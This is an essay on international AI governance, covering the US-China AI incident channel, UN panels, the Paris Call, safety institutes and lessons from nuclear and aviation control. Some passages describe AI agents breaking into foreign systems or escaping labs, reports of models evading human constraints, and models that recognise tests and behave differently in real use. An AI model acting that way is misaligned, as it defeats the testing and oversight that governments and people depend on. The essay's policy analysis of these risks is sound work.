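If an American company's AI agent broke into the computers of a Chinese port, the American government could not warn China until it knew about the breach. OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after recording it, and no federal law required it to tell the American government sooner. The speed of a direct line between governments depends on how quickly companies report incidents to their own governments, so requiring those reports would improve the line more than better equipment would.

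Officials would then have to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to mention. If they wait for certainty, the Chinese may find the agent first. A warning sent before the victim has noticed anything is believable because it admits a fault that might have stayed hidden, but the same warning sent after the victim finds the agent looks like an excuse. Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

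China might then ask for the agent's records to find and close every point of entry, but those records would also reveal what the agent could do and perhaps how the company had trained it. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. Such an exchange could describe the flaw the agent used without describing the agent.

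The terms published so far do not require either government to send a warning. Joining the channel therefore takes little commitment, and either side can easily ignore it, much like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. It can still help in a crisis where both sides want to avoid a fight but each doubts that the other does. In this situation, known as an assurance game, a few honest warnings could increase the trust on which restraint depends. The channel would not resolve a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

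### Why both governments want even this much

An AI catastrophe or terrorists using AI would hurt both the United States and China, analysts told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But both governments also value AI as a source of economic and military power. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks this makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". A way to exchange warnings is attractive partly because it lets both countries keep competing.

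China's leaders have shown more concern about extreme AI risks than foreigners often assume. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement by AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

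An essay is easy to publish and may not represent settled policy. Still, Qiushi exists mainly to tell party officials how to think about policy, so the warning is harder to dismiss as a message for foreigners. It also fits with other steps. On November 3 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). None of this shows that China would accept a limit on its own progress. A country some months behind might worry about losing control of AI but worry even more about a pause that kept it in second place.

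Bessent emphasizes a more immediate danger, saying that people are using Chinese models in cyberattacks. Many of China's best models are free to download, and developers everywhere use them. Huxiu reports that Chinese models were handling about three times as much text as American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. A serious flaw in a Chinese model would affect the United States within hours. Beijing has the same reason to want warnings from Washington, since an agent that escapes from an American laboratory can reach Chinese computers just as quickly.

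But Bessent concludes from the cyberattacks that American companies must keep their lead. A government can therefore respond to the same fear with both a warning channel and a faster race, without contradicting itself. On September 8, the United States accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. The New York talks went ahead 12 days later.

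CNN's story about the cargo ship may also have helped. It appeared two days before those talks, and Huxiu suggests that the near miss led to the channel. But on September 14, four days before the story came out, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) had already described AI as at the top of the summit agenda. Officials in Washington could have known about the incident since the spring, so it may have influenced them before the public heard of it. Neither government has linked the incident to the channel.

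Both leaders also benefit from having something to announce. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said of agriculture that the two sides might prefer to start with something easy that shows results and builds trust. He put AI and chips among the difficult subjects. The incident channel may be the easy part of a difficult subject. If so, it is weak evidence that the governments could agree on anything that would slow them down.

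### What the United Nations can ask of its members

Most countries have no frontier AI company, but AI agents can still break into their computers and their workers can still lose jobs to AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The UN may be the only place where those countries have a vote on AI governance.

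The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years and speak for themselves instead of their governments. They are to write one summary report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments how to respond. Its mandate excludes military AI, and it therefore cannot cover the subject of the Shenzhen understanding.

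The panel's companion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss the panel's findings and their own experience. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The chairs summarize the discussion, but no government has to act on the summary.

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American diplomat said that the panel went beyond the UN's authority. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese members. Its first report was due in July, which left about five months, enough time to summarize existing research but hardly to do more. Meanwhile, the United States and China moved further apart, according to the title of a briefing for a July meeting of AI experts,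 Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

A panel that cannot give orders could still affect how rivals behave. Rivals are unlikely to hold back together if they disagree about the danger. A panel with both American and Chinese scientists might bring the two governments' estimates of that danger closer and let each know what the other has been told. But it would have to persuade the people who advise presidents, and the United States has already voted against creating it.

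The United States has supported weaker measures at the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote, an American one in March on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. Neither resolution is binding, which is a large part of why every government could accept both.

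### Guterres's one-year deadline

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight would go well beyond the panel and the Dialogue, because someone other than a country's own government would examine what the country and its companies do.

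A year is very short for the UN. Its members took five years, from December 2019 to December 2024, to negotiate a convention on cybercrime, and that treaty takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it. Guterres also leaves office at the end of 2026, so a successor would have to do nearly all the persuading. Four days before the call, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A framework without the United States could still cover the sale and use of AI in the countries that joined, but not the laboratories that build most of the leading models.

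The Security Council is the one UN body that can quickly impose duties on every member state. In 2001 it used this power to require them all to outlaw the financing of terrorism. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council on AI on September 23. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so a binding rule on AI would first need their agreement.

### China's world AI cooperation organization

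China presents itself as the defender of the universal approach. On September 28, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the American-Chinese dialogue was enough of a framework for the world. The reporter said that China had favored a broad program of ethical rules and procedures, while the United States wanted a limited one about safety and alerts, and asked whether China was changing its position, since the new mechanism looked more like the American idea (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). Guo replied in more general terms that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and that exchanges with Washington were also useful (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

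Guo did not say that it was. China has little reason to choose, because a warning channel with Washington doesn't prevent it from leading a larger group elsewhere. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed such a group, a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. In September 2026, the reporter at Guo's briefing described it as recently founded by China.

Li's proposal aimed to promote cooperation on innovation, widen poorer countries' access to AI, and coordinate rules. Wider access is likely to attract the most members. A government that cannot afford its own data centers may care more about training, affordable models and computing power than about the risk of human extinction, and China has good free models to offer. In return, China would gain influence over technical standards and a larger market for its companies.

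The proposal is a light form of joint governance. It contained no inspections of AI laboratories and no limits on what members may build, and so far members' benefits are much clearer than their obligations. An organization that helps countries adopt AI could add to the danger if it spreads powerful models faster than the skill to secure them. It could also be useful in a way its founders did not stress, because members that rely on it for technology would have a reason to follow any safety standards it later attached to its help.

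### The Paris Call

Coalitions appeal to countries that are not part of the talks between Washington and Beijing and want rules sooner than the UN can provide them. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promise outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

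The words "where appropriate" let each signer decide when to test. OpenAI and Anthropic had already admitted outside assessors or agreed to do so, so the testing promise probably changes nothing for them. The promise to share alerts could matter more, because it would make a delay like OpenAI's over the Medicare breach harder to defend. But it sets no deadline, so a company that waited a month might still be keeping it. The European Union's AI Act already sets stricter reporting deadlines in France.

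The missing signatures also weaken the alerts. If an agent from Google attacked a bank in Toronto, the Paris Call would not entitle Canada to a warning. If the agent came from OpenAI, Canada would have the company's promise of a warning but none from the company's government. Having companies and countries sign the same text is a sensible way around a reluctant government, but whether the promise is kept then depends on the company's goodwill.

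More signers may join later. France launched the Paris Call on cybersecurity in 2018, also without the United States or China. The United States joined in 2021, after a change of president, and the list grew to more than a thousand governments, companies and other organizations. Signers never had to prove that they had changed anything, which helps explain why so many joined and why the call has had little effect on cyberattacks.

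A binding treaty can also require little of the countries that join it. The Council of Europe, an organization of 46 countries that deals mainly with human rights, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it under Biden. Countries that ratify it must keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies and need not apply the convention to national security. A country could meet all these duties even if one of its companies trained a model that nobody could control.

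### The AI summits

The series of international AI summits began with safety and has since moved toward spreading the technology's benefits.

| Summit | What participants agreed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union recognized that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Neither leading power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised safety frameworks; ten countries and the European Union planned a network of safety institutes | China did not join the governments' statements |
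| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signers, including China, backed inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration on sharing AI's benefits | Neither leading power |

The United States and China both signed the 2023 summit text, which only recognized a danger, and the 2026 text, which mostly concerned access to AI. No summit has produced an obligation that a government could violate. The most specific promises came from companies. In New Delhi, for example, they offered to share aggregated data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages, which would be helpful but would not stop a dangerous model.

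The summits have had more effect through what they started. The first summit's hosts commissioned a scientific report, and Britain and the United States used the occasion to announce institutes for testing AI. Ministers who want something to announce will sometimes fund an institution, which can continue after they lose interest. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### The safety institutes and their network

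AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study how to test them well. The international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission. China did not take part. In February 2025 it presented its own counterpart, an association of existing research institutions.

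Britain's AI Safety Institute has since become the AI Security Institute, in February 2025, and that June the Trump administration turned its American counterpart into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's new name suggests less interest in restraint, but it also made it easier for the Trump administration, which dislikes talk of AI safety, to stay involved. The members' central task remained testing.

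They have carried out joint tests to find out whether different institutes get the same answer about the same model. Their third exercise, in 2025, tested agents in several languages for risks that included leaking sensitive information, helping with fraud and carrying out cyberattacks. The members learned that apparently minor choices, such as how many steps an agent may take, can change the result. This matters because an agreement to bar any model that fails a test will break down over a technicality if one country's institute passes a model that another's fails.

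Members of the network have to contribute staff and agree on methods, which is a real but modest commitment. They do not have to test every model, publish their findings or act on a bad result. An institute usually depends on companies for access to models before release, and it could block a model only if national law gave it that power. The network could supply the common measurements for a stricter agreement, but China is outside it, so the two leading powers have no shared set of tests. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected in November would have been a first step toward shared tests.

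### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which came out of the Bletchley Park summit, gathers research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, leads it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. Like the UN panel, the report makes no recommendations. Governments that support it contribute experts and some prestige, but they can disregard its findings. Bengio said that the United States commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to endorse it.

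The report and the UN panel overlap, and Bengio is involved in both. The report began earlier and can concentrate on the most capable models, while the panel has a mandate from the General Assembly and also covers AI's benefits. Having both may waste some effort, but it also makes it harder for one government to suppress the scientific findings by withdrawing from one of them.

The report finds that models have become better at telling a test from real use. A model may therefore behave well during testing and differently in real use. This is a problem for the testing that the Paris Call, the institutes and the American-Chinese dialogue all envisage, because governments could agree on a common test, carry it out honestly and still approve a dangerous model.

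## Nuclear technology and the long path from failed control to treaties

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent in debates over whether rival powers can jointly control a dangerous technology. The first attempt, in 1946, was the most ambitious, and it failed. Over the next 40 years the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a series of smaller measures, most of them while each side had thousands of warheads ready to use against the other.

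### The plans of 1946

Pressure for joint control was very strong in the months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the public expected atomic bombs to wipe out cities in any future major war, and that scientists from the American bomb project organized to lobby for international control. Drastic proposals no longer sounded naive because a terrible war had just ended. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to the creation of a UN Atomic Energy Commission.

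Three months later a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the first detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, for the US State Department. They thought inspections alone could not work, since a country could use the same uranium for electricity or for bombs. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and refineries and do all the dangerous work itself. Countries could still run power reactors on fuel the authority had treated, which the experts wrongly believed would make it unusable in bombs. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that none would have a large head start if the arrangement collapsed.

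President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and changed the plan considerably before taking it to the UN in June 1946. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own plan a few days later.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
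|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The authority owns and runs them | Private companies run them under license or inspection | Each country keeps its own |
| American bombs | Washington gives them up in the last stage | Washington gives them up after controls are working | Washington destroys them within three months |
| Violations | The plan relies on openness and early warning | Swift punishment that no country can veto | National courts punish offenders, and the veto remains |

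Much of Moscow's problem with Baruch's plan was the order of its steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs and could go on making more. Truman's own commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, observed that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the Americans did not know how far its scientists had come or how much uranium it had. Under the plan, it would have had to show both cards at the start, and Washington could then have withdrawn. American bomber crews could also have used the survey to find targets.

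Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union on any terms. American allies also dominated the UN, and a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation expected any international authority to be American in practice. Baruch argued most in public about the veto, which mattered little because, as his critics pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, and the only serious response was war.

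In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it.

Fairer terms would probably not have saved the plan for international control of nuclear weapons. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and thought he could catch up. Many American officials thought he couldn't do so soon, and one US war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. It ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Although the public saw a shared danger, leaders in both governments thought they could win an arms race, or at least survive one, so acting alone still looked better to them than joint control.

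Monitoring also posed a problem that had little to do with anyone's personality. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, and anything less would have left room for a secret program. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied both sides. They also warn that this is a single case, with much better records on the American side, so the reasons people gave at the time are more instructive than the outcome.

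Fear of the bomb led some people to favor war over joint control. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell did too, according to a listener at one of his speeches, because he thought a war between two nuclear powers would come sooner or later and would be far worse. A shared danger can therefore create pressure to disarm the other side by force.

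### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. In October 1962 American planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two governments were close to war. Their messages had to pass through embassies, translators and telegraph offices. One long letter from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Washington in full. When he decided to withdraw the missiles, Radio Moscow broadcast his reply so it would arrive sooner.

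In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline. It carried written messages because spoken remarks in a foreign language are easy to misunderstand. The agreement was easy to reach because neither side had to reveal a secret or give up a weapon, and each was safer if the other could explain itself quickly. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American carrier planes were flying to help a damaged US ship, not joining the fighting. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 has a similar purpose.

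Two months after the hotline agreement, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The public was angry about these tests because radioactive strontium from them had turned up in milk and in children's teeth. Underground tests remained legal, mainly because governments could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. So the treaty banned the tests that each side could detect from a distance. It ended most of the fallout, which was the harm people could see, and much of the public anger faded. But it did not restrain the arms race, and the American and Soviet militaries each carried out more tests after the treaty than before.

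### The International Atomic Energy Agency

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that countries share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy under international supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It was far weaker than the authority the experts of 1946 had wanted, because it owned no mines and had no power over existing arsenals. Members could get help with reactors and with nuclear techniques in medicine and farming if they accepted checks that they were not using this help to make weapons. The superpowers could agree to this partly because they gave up so little.

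As Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) describe in *Governing dual-use technologies*, the International Atomic Energy Agency has a board of 35 countries. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22, taking regional balance into account. Inspectors look for secret weapons work and report to the board. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, but the board can refer a country to the UN Security Council.

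Iran's case shows how much depends on what states do after inspectors report. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors confirmed that the country had broken its obligations. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and close inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the agency had reported that Iran was complying, and Iran gradually stopped observing the limits. In June 2025 the agency's board again declared Iran in breach, and Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

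Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, concludes that an agency like the IAEA can supply information that governments trust, but that enforcement depends on what the great powers want. The IAEA's information had gaps at first because for decades its inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons program outside those sites. The agency learned the extent of that program only after Iraq lost the 1991 war, and members then negotiated broader inspection rights.

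### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and mutual vulnerability

In the early 1960s the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, he also thought the cost of acquiring them might fall by a factor of two to five, which would put them within reach of many more countries. The superpowers, still enemies in most respects, began serious negotiations in 1965 to prevent the weapons from spreading.

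The result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The five countries that had already tested a nuclear weapon could keep their arsenals, and those that joined promised to negotiate toward disarmament. All other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, but kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, China, India and Israel have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six and later dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. This result is much better than McNamara feared. The treaty is one reason, and another is that some of these countries relied on American protection.

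According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, argue that joint control failed in 1946 because the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a partial success, became possible only when the superpowers had reached mutual vulnerability, meaning that each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. An agreement could no longer lock one side into weakness, and every new nuclear state was another place where a war that would destroy both superpowers might begin.

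The timing fits this explanation, but the treaty also required little of the superpowers, which could keep building warheads and did. The deep commitments, in Downs and colleagues' sense, came from countries such as West Germany and Japan, which could have built a bomb and promised not to. Moscow also would not sign until Washington dropped its plan for a joint nuclear force that would include West Germany, which it did in the mid-1960s. Mutual vulnerability may have been necessary, but it was not enough, and we cannot tell from a single treaty how much it contributed.

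The superpowers' ability to destroy each other probably mattered more for the later treaties in which they limited their own arsenals. Under START I, signed in 1991, each side could keep inspectors around the clock at certain missile facilities of the other, something Stalin would never have allowed. Russia stopped inspections under the last treaty in the series, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the next February because of Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. Being able to destroy each other gives governments a reason to make agreements, but it does not keep them from letting those agreements lapse. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of a three-way arms race among the United States, China and Russia.

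The United States and China may already share an interest in keeping dangerous AI capabilities from everyone else, similar to the interest that led to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability but could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. The two rivals could agree to restrict others' access even if they refuse to limit themselves.

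### How reactor operators became responsible for one another

In civil nuclear power, companies began a different kind of joint governance. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar accident had begun at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. A presidential inquiry found that the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The Commission required license applicants to analyze only accidents with a single failure, but the one at Three Mile Island involved two independent failures.

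By the end of the year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced plant staff to inspect every American plant. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that INPO also gathers the chief executives in a closed session each year and shows them how all the plants rank. Executives whose plants rank lowest must face colleagues who know that an accident at one of those plants could ruin them all.

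The operators had several reasons to see one another's accidents as their own problem. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective than*, stresses insurance. The federal Price-Anderson Act required all operators to contribute if an accident at any plant caused more damage than that plant's insurance covered. But at the time each owed at most $5 million per reactor for an accident, a small fraction of a plant's cost. The greater threat was probably political. After Three Mile Island, the regulator stopped issuing licenses for a time and ordered expensive changes at plants across the country, including well-run ones, and another meltdown might have shut down the whole industry.

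The inspections seem to have worked. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews and found that safety practices had been appalling before the accident and improved enormously after it. But the inspectors also needed pressure from insurers and the federal regulator. Devanney notes that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, years of INPO criticism had little effect until 1987, when the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticized the owner's management, and the top executives left.

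The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives protesters much of the credit for American nuclear safety culture, which it says began with local opponents of new plants who learned enough engineering and law to find each plant's specific faults. This is compatible with Rees's account, because the protesters made it believable that an accident could end the industry, which gave careful operators a reason to care whether others were careless.

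### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals, and the Soviet government was able to keep the accident secret for about two decades because most of the contamination stayed inside the country. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and wind carried the contamination abroad, which made secrecy impossible. The government told other countries nothing for more than two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant set off radiation alarms and traced the contamination to a source outside Sweden.

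In September 1986 the members of the IAEA adopted a treaty on early notification, and it took effect in October, six months after the Chernobyl accident. A government must immediately warn other countries, directly or through the IAEA, if an accident might send dangerous amounts of radiation across its borders. The warning must give the time, place and nature of the accident. The country where the accident happens decides whether the danger is serious enough to report, and the treaty sets no penalty for failing to report it. The treaty also doesn't require governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

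Governments could finish the treaty so quickly because it didn't require them to reveal how reactors or weapons worked. A government also gave up little by promising to report radiation if it expected its neighbors to detect it anyway.

Operators learned from Chernobyl that an accident on another continent could harm them, even if it happened under a different economic system. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987, and Italy closed all its reactors, although none resembled the one in Ukraine. In 1989, operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), modeled on INPO. Its members inspect one another's plants and exchange reports of accidents and near misses.

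WANO has no world regulator behind it. It keeps its reports confidential, which encourages operators to be frank but keeps the public from learning about a bad plant. For its first two decades, it had no firm schedule for visiting every plant. Its members committed to a review at least every four years only after the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan. Like the wider inspection rights that followed Iraq's secret program, this improvement came after a failure.

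### When rivals share safety technology

Sometimes a government wants its rival's weapons to be safer. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States had good reason to want such locks on Soviet warheads, because a rogue Soviet officer could have killed millions of Americans.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared cases in which the United States did and did not help the Soviet Union, Russia and China with nuclear safety and security. According to Hatz's summary, Ding found that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides mattered most. An official can explain a simple device in a conversation, but a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work together for a long time, and each side risks exposing sensitive information about its own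 weapons. Helping with complex technology therefore requires much more trust.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of these locks to AI. It recommends that the two countries begin with incident reports and procedures for managing risk, because technical help with safety might also make Chinese AI more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes a similar danger in joint tests of whether a model can help someone make biological or nuclear weapons, since the testers might have to reveal national secrets.

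Ding's result also suggests that governments should build trust before they need it, and RAND makes the same point about contacts between experts. Those contacts are now limited. In July 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, brought American and Chinese specialists together near Beijing at a nuclear security center the two governments opened ten years earlier. NTI (2026) reports that rivalry has derailed the official exchanges, so only the unofficial ones continue.

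### How well the comparison with AI holds

Hatz found the 43 works in her review by searching two scholarly databases, a collection of preprints and the web for English-language publications, and then following their references. The works cover the early control of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

She mainly finds that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. Researchers adapt concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence. One group, for example, proposes that states could deter each other from seizing a dominant lead in AI by threatening to sabotage the necessary data centers. Others study the Baruch Plan to learn what to avoid, or cite it as proof that governments can take radical proposals seriously. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

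This is a fair defense of studying the history, but it does little to show that any particular lesson is right. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or making a recommendation, so her sample favors people who found lessons in it. A comparison can also produce many ideas even if most of them are bad.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out that anyone can copy software and that AI's strategic value rises gradually, without a clear threshold like acquiring a bomb. They fear that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular industries.

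AI is also a general-purpose technology. Hospitals, banks and armies may all use the same model, so a ban would block far more useful work than a ban on bombs. This is a strong objection to controlling all AI, but a weaker one to controlling only its most dangerous forms. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, would consider nuclear-style control only for AI that could do serious harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory*, adds that governments negotiated the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear uses, because the technology itself did not provide one. They could negotiate a similar line for AI.

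Private ownership also makes AI harder to govern by treaty. In 1946 two governments controlled nearly everything that mattered in nuclear technology, so an agreement between them would have been enough. A government that signs an AI agreement also has to make its companies comply.

Dangerous AI development is also harder to detect than a nuclear weapons program. A nuclear test shakes the ground, and a bomb program needs uranium. A data center that trains a dangerous model looks like any other data center, and the finished model fits on a few storage drives. Inspectors could count the chips, but that would not stop a finished model from spreading. The hope of keeping a capability within a small group of countries for decades is therefore the part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that carries over least well to AI.

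Mutual vulnerability may not arise with AI as it did with nuclear weapons. Once a country can strike back after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, which made limits easier to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point beyond which more capable AI would stop being useful. If there is none, the side that is behind will always have a reason to catch up before it signs. The AI case is more hopeful in another respect. A stored warhead poses little threat to its owner, but a company or country could lose control of its own AI. A government that believed it could lose control would have a reason for restraint that neither Truman nor Stalin had.

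The lesson about the order of steps still applies despite all these differences, because it comes from how rivals deal with each other rather than from anything specific to uranium. If China had to open its data centers first while American companies went on training new models, it would object as Wallace did on Moscow's behalf. The two sides would have to disclose and give up things at the same pace, which is hard when one has more to give up.

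The duty to warn also carries over to AI, but other countries may find AI incidents harder to detect. After Chernobyl, they could measure the radiation themselves. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer system, the victim may never notice, and the best evidence may be in the developer's records. An AI treaty on early notification would therefore have to require developers to keep and search these records.

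Peer inspection would be harder for AI companies than it was for nuclear power companies. In 1979 most American power companies were regional monopolies. A company in Pennsylvania could share everything it knew with one in Oregon without losing customers, and its customers couldn't switch if it shut down a plant for repairs. AI companies fear one another's accidents, as the reactor operators did, but they also compete for the same customers and researchers. An inspector from a rival company could pass on trade secrets, so outside evaluators are a better choice. An AI company that had fallen behind its rivals would also be more tempted to ignore a poor inspection result than a power company was. Even the power companies needed a regulator that could shut down a plant, and AI companies would probably need a regulator with similar power sooner.

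## Aviation and common standards enforced through access to airspace

An international agency writes the safety standards for civil aviation, but only national regulators can ban an unsafe airline or ground an airplane. Governments accept the common rules largely because their airlines need permission to enter other countries' airspace.

### Why governments agreed early

The Paris Convention of 1919 recognized that each state controls the air above its territory. In late 1944, delegates from 52 states met in Chicago to plan postwar air routes. The *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation*, signed that December, keeps the principle and forbids scheduled international flights into a country without its permission. Every government could therefore attach safety conditions to the access that foreign airlines wanted. The convention's standards do not apply to military aircraft, which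 made them easier to accept. Even so, the Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference and did not join the convention until 1970.

Some common rules need little enforcement. An airline that invented its own radio signals would gain no advantage over competitors and would endanger its own planes. Rules on maintenance and pilot training need more enforcement, because an airline can save money by neglecting either without passengers noticing.

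Careful airlines also have a reason to worry about careless ones, since a crash can frighten people away from flying in general, though this effect may be weaker than it sounds. Borenstein and Zimmerman, in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), found that before the United States deregulated air travel in 1978, a crash had little effect on demand even for the airline involved. Perhaps passengers stayed calm because they trusted regulators to respond. The need for access to airspace probably better explains why governments comply.

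### How a standard becomes law

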